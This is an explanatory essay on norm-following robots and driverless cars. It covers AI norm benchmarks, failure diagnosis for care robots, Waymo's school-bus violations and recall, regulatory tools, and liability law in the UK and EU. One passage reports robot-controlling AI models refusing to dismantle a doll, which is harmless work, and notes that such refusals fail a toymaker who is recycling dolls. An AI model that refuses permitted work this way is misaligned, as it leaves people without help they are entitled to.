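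Language models are now the most widely used systems for learning norms, because they have learned from an enormous number of human judgements in text. Gemini 1.5 Pro scored 83.6% with no constitution, which shows how much a model can learn this way. But nobody can look up where the model learned a norm or whose norm it was, so this kind of learning is the hardest to audit.

Physical situations have been harder for such models than written ones. *EgoNormia* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses short videos filmed from a person's viewpoint to test whether models can choose what that person should do next. The norms cover areas such as privacy, politeness and personal space. People chose the best action about 92% of the time, while the best model of early 2025 did so about half the time. Models have advanced a great deal since, so the score is out of date, but the benchmark tests for conduct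 that questions about injury leave out. A robot can be rude without hurting anyone, for example by walking between two people in conversation.

*Inspect Robots* (2026) tested much newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, by letting them control robot arms. The researchers gave six models four unsafe instructions, involving a doll, a burner, a toaster and a brick. Four of the six refused to mutilate the doll in most trials. Cutting up a doll injures no one, so these refusals probably reflect a learned sense of what is disturbing. Most people would approve of the refusals in a family home, but a toymaker who needs old dolls taken apart for recycling would find the robot useless. Once the test was ready, each further model took only 3 to 8 hours, so a company could repeat it after every update.

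### Using the methods together

The table compares how each method would handle the norm that a robot should knock before it enters a bedroom.

| | Formal rule | Constitution | Learned norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can an outsider see why the robot went in? | Yes, from the log | Partly, from the model's explanation | Rarely |
| What if the door is already open? | Needs its own exception | The model judges from the rule's wording | Depends on similar cases it has learned from |
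| What if the robot moves to a home where nobody knocks? | Someone rewrites the rule | Someone edits a sentence | The robot can learn from the new residents |

A robot's makers could combine several methods. They could write formal rules for the few duties where an error may kill someone, such as calling for help after a fall. A constitution could cover the rest of the robot's work, and the robot could learn from the household when to knock. The formal rules would have to take priority, or a robot could learn from an impatient family that late emergency calls are acceptable.

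The layers also have to work at different speeds. A large model may need seconds to process a scene, and a person can step in front of the robot in less time. Tsai and colleagues therefore favour a fast safety layer underneath the model that can change or block a movement by itself. That layer still needs enough information about the situation. In one experiment they describe, a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds and spilled it. If the cup had held hot tea, the spill could have scalded the person the stop was meant to protect. When the software accounted for the liquid, the arm needed 0.87 seconds to stop and tilted the water by about 5 degrees instead of 22.

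### Misperceiving, misreading and following a bad rule

A machine built to follow rules can still do something wrong because it misperceived the scene, misread the rule or correctly followed a bad rule. Any of these could explain why a care robot fails to call for help when a woman falls in her bathroom.

| Failure | What happened | How to find out | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misperceiving the scene | The camera took her for a heap of towels | Replay the case with the correct facts | Better sensors or a safety margin |
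| Misreading the rule | She was sitting against the bath, and the software counts only people lying flat as "on the floor" | Show the software's definition to the people who wrote the rule | Publish a definition with the rule |
| Following a bad rule | She was unconscious, and the rule forbade a call without her agreement | Ask the people affected whether they accept the result | Change the rule |

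Misperception seems to be the most common failure in current experiments. In the simulation with the cube, 35 of every 100 runs were unlawful, and perfect perception would have prevented about 28 of those. Tsai and colleagues also cite 30 trials of a four-legged robot that inferred safety rules, and the boundaries they implied, from its camera images. The robot respected every correct boundary, and its failures came from misunderstanding the situation or putting a boundary in the wrong place.

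Misreading a rule is harder to notice because the machine's own records show no violation. A robot that measures from the centre of the cube will log a run as compliant even when a corner of the cube crosses the forbidden cell. The banana case is similar, since the model identified the fruit correctly but applied the word "fragile" too broadly.

A bad rule can pass every technical test. Under one of the rehabilitation robot's rules, if a patient stops exercising after too few repetitions, the robot encourages him to continue. If it has already encouraged him, it asks how he would like to proceed. The last step is to check whether he has a physical problem and should stop. A man who stops early because his knee hurts would therefore hear encouragement first, and the enforcement program would correctly accept this because it follows the rule. The order is meant to avoid needless interruptions,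 and the robot's other software handles severe problems, but his physiotherapist might still want the robot to check for pain first.

Misdiagnosing a failure can make it worse. The rule treats anyone on the floor who doesn't answer as an emergency, so it could cause 35 false emergency calls a week for the Muslim user who kneels to pray five times a day. If the camera noticed her on the floor only half the time, there would be about 17 false calls. An engineer who blamed the camera for them might install a better one that noticed her every time, which would raise the number to 35.

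## Enforcing the rules and assigning responsibility

After a company finds out why its machine broke a rule, it still has to fix the fault, and outsiders need a way to make sure it does. The best-documented example so far involves Waymo's driverless taxis and American school buses.

### Stopped school buses

Texas requires drivers to stop for a school bus that is loading or unloading children with its red lights flashing, and Georgia has a similar rule. In September 2025, a Waymo car in Atlanta drove around a stopped bus while children were getting off. NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, opened an investigation the next month. Because Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week, NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably happened before.

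After the news from Atlanta, Austin's school district checked recordings from the cameras on its buses. According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo's self-driving vehicles pass Austin ISD school buses at least 20 times*, no bus driver had reported a problem, but the recordings showed violations going back to the first week of the school year in August. Atlanta's public schools recorded six violations.

In its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced at least some of the violations to a conflict between two of its own rules. The cars were designed to stop for school buses, but also to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which include school buses. A software release that reached most of the fleet in mid-September changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a correctly stopped car as being in the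 bus's way, and the car drove on. This is a good argument for publishing how such rules are ranked, since any parent would know that stopping for a school bus should come first.

Waymo installed corrected software between 5 and 17 November. The school district's lawyers wrote to the company on 20 November. Austin ISD's *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), their letter, reports 19 violations, about 1.5 a week. Five came after Waymo assured the district on 5 November that updates were in place, though some of the cars involved may not yet have had the new software. In one violation, a student was still in the road. The district asked Waymo to stop operating for about eight hours each school day, while buses were running, but Waymo disagreed about the risk and refused.

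On 10 December Waymo filed a formal recall of 3,067 vehicles, all of which already had the new software. It reported no collisions and linked 12 citations to the fault. Austin alone had 19 violations, so the cars may have had other faults too. Waymo believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

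In early December the district lent Waymo seven buses for four hours of tests, but the violations continued and the total reached 24 by mid-January, School Transportation News reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

At least one of the later violations had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the federal accident investigators, describes an empty Waymo car that was the first vehicle to stop for a bus on 12 January. The car sent a query to a remote assistant in Michigan about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Putting Waymo's two rules in the right order could not have prevented this, because the car had correctly stopped before the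 assistant gave it the wrong answer.

In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, a new inquiry, into 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the school bus incidents it identified happened after Waymo finished installing its software fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA is investigating whether the fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents, but it has not found that the fix failed. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no citations since March. That is consistent with NHTSA's count if most of the later incidents happened during the winter.

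### How a safer driver can keep breaking a rule

Waymo analysed more than 270 million driverless miles up to June 2026 and found that its cars were in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, as Fortune reported in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). A Waymo spokesperson told The Independent that its cars had 12 times fewer crashes that injured pedestrians.

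An overall crash rate is a poor measure of how well a car follows one particular rule. Waymo's cars had 18 injury crashes for every 100 that human drivers would have had. If passing stopped school buses had caused one more, the reduction would have been 81% instead of 82%. Much of the reduction probably comes from the cars never being drunk, tired or distracted, which helps on every trip. Stopped school buses are rare, and passing one usually injures nobody, so a fleet can make this mistake every week without visibly affecting its safety record.

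The school district's assistant police chief complained that human drivers tend not to reoffend after a ticket, whereas "the Waymos were not learning" (The Texas Tribune, 2026). The comparison is partly unfair because it treats a whole fleet as one driver. Suppose 200 Waymo cars in Austin each met two stopped buses a week. At 1.5 violations a week across the fleet, they would pass a bus illegally about once in 267 encounters. A person who met as many buses as each car and had the same violation rate would seem to have learned from her ticket, because she would pass a bus illegally only about once in two and a half years.

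The complaint is still partly justified. Every human driver has to learn separately, but Waymo can correct all its cars with one update, and its engineers had identified the fault in October. The people of Austin could also welcome a taxi service that prevents injuries overall and still insist that it stop for school buses, since it can do both.

### Pricing a breach or preventing it

A fine changes a company's conduct only if paying it costs more than obeying the rule. San Francisco gave Waymo 4,178 parking tickets in 2025 and another 4,131 by mid-July 2026, according to city data obtained by Gazetteer SF and cited in *Waymo Tailgates, Tries to Pass CHP Blockade In SF* (Maxwell, 2026). The fines came to $957,008, or about $115 each. Waymo had more than 1,200 cars in the Bay Area, according to *Waymo Slapped With About 8,300 Traffic tickets in 18 Months* (Herger, 2026), so in 2026 the fines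 cost it at most about $14 a week per car, a small expense for a taxi business.

Herger defends Waymo, arguing that San Francisco has too few legal places for taxis to stop near their passengers. More loading bays might prevent more violations than higher fines would. But Waymo's cars received 577 of the tickets at a single address near Pier 39. The company could have removed that address from its list of stopping places and asked passengers to walk a little further.

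On 11 November 2026, California's motor vehicle department took a stronger measure and barred Waymo from the state's freeways. Three of the company's cars had driven into an active construction closure, and another had apparently tried to get past highway patrol cars holding back traffic. The department had already imposed restrictions after similar incidents in May, according to KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026). Waymo said the construction-site incidents involved no injuries or collisions, as Paoletto (2026) reports in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*.

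| Tool | Example | Effect on the fleet |
|---|---|---|
| Fine | San Francisco's parking tickets | Puts a price on the breach, unless the fine exceeds the gain |
| Notice to the company | California's notices for traffic violations | Builds a record that the licensing authority can act on |
| Recall | Waymo's school bus software | Changes every car, but works only if the company has found the cause |
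| Limit on where machines may operate | California's freeway order | Prevents the breach wherever the limit applies, even if nobody knows the cause |
| Withdrawal of permission | Cruise in California, 2023 | Stops the whole service, including its benefits |

A notice has more influence than a parking ticket because it goes to California's motor vehicle department, which can limit the number of cars a company runs, their speed or the area they serve. A city that only collects fines cannot impose these limits. California companies must report each notice to the department within 72 hours, or within 24 if the police officer asks for a priority review.

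Waymo had finished the repair three weeks before the recall, so the recall's value was mainly legal. It put Waymo's explanation and promised remedy on record, and NHTSA could check both a year later. During that year the cars kept driving past schools. The freeway order shifts the burden of proof to Waymo, which must show that it has corrected the problem before it can return. The order also led Waymo to suspend freeway rides in every market, not just California, as Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

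Limits can also protect people while engineers develop a repair. When Waymo found that its cars might drive into standing water on faster roads, it updated its maps and tightened its weather restrictions while it worked on a permanent fix, according to NHTSA's acknowledgement of the recall.

But a limit that is too broad can do harm. If Waymo's figures apply to Austin, taking its cars off the road for eight hours a day would expose passengers who switched to human drivers to more than five times the risk of an injury crash. Keeping the cars off only the streets with bus stops during those hours would protect the children while exposing fewer passengers to that added risk. The district already knows where its buses stop, so it could give the company a map.

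Withdrawing permission makes most sense when the regulator can no longer trust the company. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended the company's driverless permits, partly because it believed Cruise had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise halted its driverless service nationwide, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. The suspension gave other companies good reason to pay attention, but a regulator can't suspend a company's permits every time one of its cars parks illegally.

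### The responsibility gap

These tools are meant to change what a company does next, but they don't settle who deserves blame for harm already done. Waymo built the software for its cars, owns them, and employs or contracts the people who assist the cars, so it is the obvious party to hold responsible for the school bus violations. With other machines, some philosophers think there may be nobody who can fairly be held responsible.

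In *The responsibility gap*, Andreas Matthias (2004) argued that people are responsible for a machine only if they can know how it will behave and can control it. The maker of a lawnmower meets this condition, or could have met it by taking more care. But a machine that learns can develop behaviour that neither its maker nor its user could predict. Blaming either of them would be unfair, and the machine itself can't meaningfully take the blame. This leaves a responsibility gap, in which no person seems fairly answerable for harm caused by the machine's behaviour.

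In *Killer Robots*, Robert Sparrow (2007) applied similar reasoning to an autonomous weapon that commits a war crime. The programmers may have warned the army that the weapon could choose the wrong targets. The commander who sent it out did not control its choice. Punishing the weapon makes no sense if it can't suffer. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong, because in war somebody must be responsible for each death.

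One reply is that a company can foresee a kind of harm without predicting each case. Suppose a company sells 50,000 household robots and expects each to scald someone once in 100,000 years of use. It can't know which robot will do it, but it should expect a scalding about every two years. By selling the robots, the company accepts that risk on other people's behalf, and it can be answerable for that decision. The law already treats owners of dangerous animals in much the same way.

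Sven Nyholm (2018) argues in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that today's autonomous machines pursue goals people have set and act under human supervision, so responsibility should normally lie with the people who direct them and can change how they work. This argument fits driverless cars, whose makers monitor and update them, but it applies less well when a small firm buys a model it can't inspect and puts it into a robot.

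Matthias's argument is strongest against blaming individuals. An engineer who followed good practice may have done nothing wrong even if the robot later hurts someone. The company can still pay compensation and improve the machine, but this may not satisfy the injured person. John Danaher's *Robots, law and the retribution gap* (2016) points out that people often want a guilty person to punish, and harm by robots may leave them without one. Making the engineer a scapegoat would be a poor solution. The law can ensure that victims are compensated and machines are corrected, even if in some cases there is no one to blame.

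### Who answers in Britain and the European Union

Once the relevant parts of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 are in force, prosecutors won't be able to charge the person in the driver's seat over how an authorised car drives itself, because a company will be responsible for that instead. That person will still have other duties, such as insuring the car and taking over when it gives proper warning. The Act also makes it a crime for a company to give the regulator false or misleading safety information, with heavier penalties if this leads to a death or serious injury.

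Separate rules cover compensation. Under a 2018 Act, when an automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must normally pay the victim first. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever is liable, such as the manufacturer. An injured cyclist therefore doesn't have to work out whether a camera, a map or the software was at fault.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers household robots as well as cars. It is already law, but it applies only to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. A robot sold in November 2026 stays under the 1985 directive, even if it injures someone in 2030.

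Under both directives, a manufacturer must pay for injuries caused by its defective products, even if the manufacturer was not careless. The new directive explicitly counts software as a product, including an AI model built into a robot. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. When judging this, courts must consider how the product may keep learning. The manufacturer remains liable for defects caused by later updates under its control.

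The injured person must still prove the defect, the harm and the link between them, which is difficult when the evidence is inside a neural network. The new directive therefore lets a court order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company refuses, the court presumes a defect. The court can also presume a defect when the case is so technical that proof would be excessively difficult, but the injured person must still show that a defect is likely.

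### A robot that obeys and injures a visitor

Suppose a woman in Lyon buys a household robot in January 2027. She tells it to hurry and bring a pan of hot soup to the table. A visitor bends down for his napkin, the robot bumps into him, and the soup scalds his arm. His losses come to €30,000.

The robot's obedience does not excuse its maker. People often tell others to hurry, so the maker should have foreseen the order. The maker also decided how the robot would weigh an order against the safety of someone nearby. If the robot put speed ahead of safety, a court would probably find it defective. The robot's records would be important evidence, and the visitor could ask the court to make the company disclose them. He would first need to know which company to sue. This is one reason for the traceable codes that China has proposed for humanoids.

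If the fault was in an AI model from another company, that supplier can be liable too. Liu warns that responsibility becomes harder to assign because companies supplying models and platforms may control what a robot can do, while the harm occurs far away where the robot is used. Under the directive, the visitor avoids much of this problem because he can claim the full amount from either company, and the two must settle their shares between themselves. A model supplier with strong bargaining power may still use its contract to pass the cost back to a small robot maker.

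National law determines the owner's liability. In France, people are usually liable for harm done by things in their keeping, even if they were not careless. In many other countries, the visitor would have to show that the owner had been careless, and an ordinary request for soup might not count as careless. In 2025, the European Commission withdrew a separate proposal that would have made such claims easier in cases involving AI.

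| What the evidence shows | Who owes the visitor money | Who may bear the cost in the end |
|---|---|---|
| The supplier's model failed to detect him | Maker and model supplier, each for the full €30,000 | Depends on their contract and national law |
| The maker's rule put hurrying above keeping a safe distance | Maker | Maker |
| The same rule, but the owner had also switched off the robot's slow mode and was 30% to blame | Maker for the full €30,000, and the owner under national law | Maker €21,000, owner or her insurer €9,000 |
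| He fainted against the robot too suddenly for any machine to stop | Probably the owner in France, perhaps nobody elsewhere | The owner's insurer, or the visitor himself |

As the last case shows, a person can be badly hurt even when the product is sound and everyone behaves well. Insurance could fill this practical gap. Many home policies cover injuries to visitors, but an owner should check that hers includes robots, since EU law does not require her to insure one. If one robot in 10,000 caused such an injury each year, compensation of €30,000 per injury would cost €3 per robot per year, plus the insurer's expenses. A government could require makers to include that cover in the price. The insurer would pay the visitor promptly, then recover the money from the maker or model supplier if the robot was defective.

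### From incident records to better rules

Compensation for the scald does not prevent other robots from carrying hot soup too fast. The maker has to find out whether other robots have nearly scalded someone, which means recording near misses as well as injuries. None of the school bus violations that led to Waymo's recall involved a collision, so a record of crashes alone would have missed them.

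Each entry should give the cause of the violation, because a count of violations can't show which repair is needed. Some of Waymo's early violations happened because the cars gave higher priority to not delaying the bus than to staying stopped. The violation on 12 January happened because a remote assistant gave a wrong answer. That would call for better training, a clearer picture on the assistant's screen, or a rule that the car stays stopped if the assistant's answer conflicts with its sensor data. Britain's 2024 Act provides for inspectors who, like air accident investigators, investigate incidents involving automated vehicles to find the causes and not to assign blame. People may speak more openly to such inspectors than to a court.

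The people who wrote a rule should see the cases where it failed. If 30 of 40 near misses with hot liquid followed an order to hurry, the maker could forbid the robot from speeding up while carrying anything hot. Users and carers might point out that the robot should still move quickly if the kitchen is on fire, so the new rule would need an exception. Other makers could then adopt the rule and the exception before their own robots hurt anyone.

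After a repair, somebody has to check that it worked. At the old rate of 1.5 violations a week, an unrepaired fleet in Austin would have had about a 5% chance of going two weeks without one. If Waymo has had no citations there since March, roughly 20 school weeks in which the old rate would have produced about 30 violations, the cars have almost certainly improved. But a fleet that still passed a bus illegally once every seven weeks on average would have about a 6% chance of the same clean record, and violations that nobody notices don't lead to citations.

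Outsiders need their own records for this. Austin discovered the problem because it had put cameras on its buses, not because Waymo or a passer-by reported it. According to Bot Mutiny, NHTSA keeps some of the incident totals in its new inquiry confidential, so parents can't do the calculation themselves. Homes usually have no independent camera, and few people would want one, so regulators will depend more on the maker's records there. Regulators should be able to inspect those records without waiting for someone to sue.

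A repair can also create a new fault. Waymo's rule about not holding up priority vehicles had caused no known trouble with school buses until an update changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. After each update, engineers should therefore replay every recorded incident, including those that seem unrelated to it.
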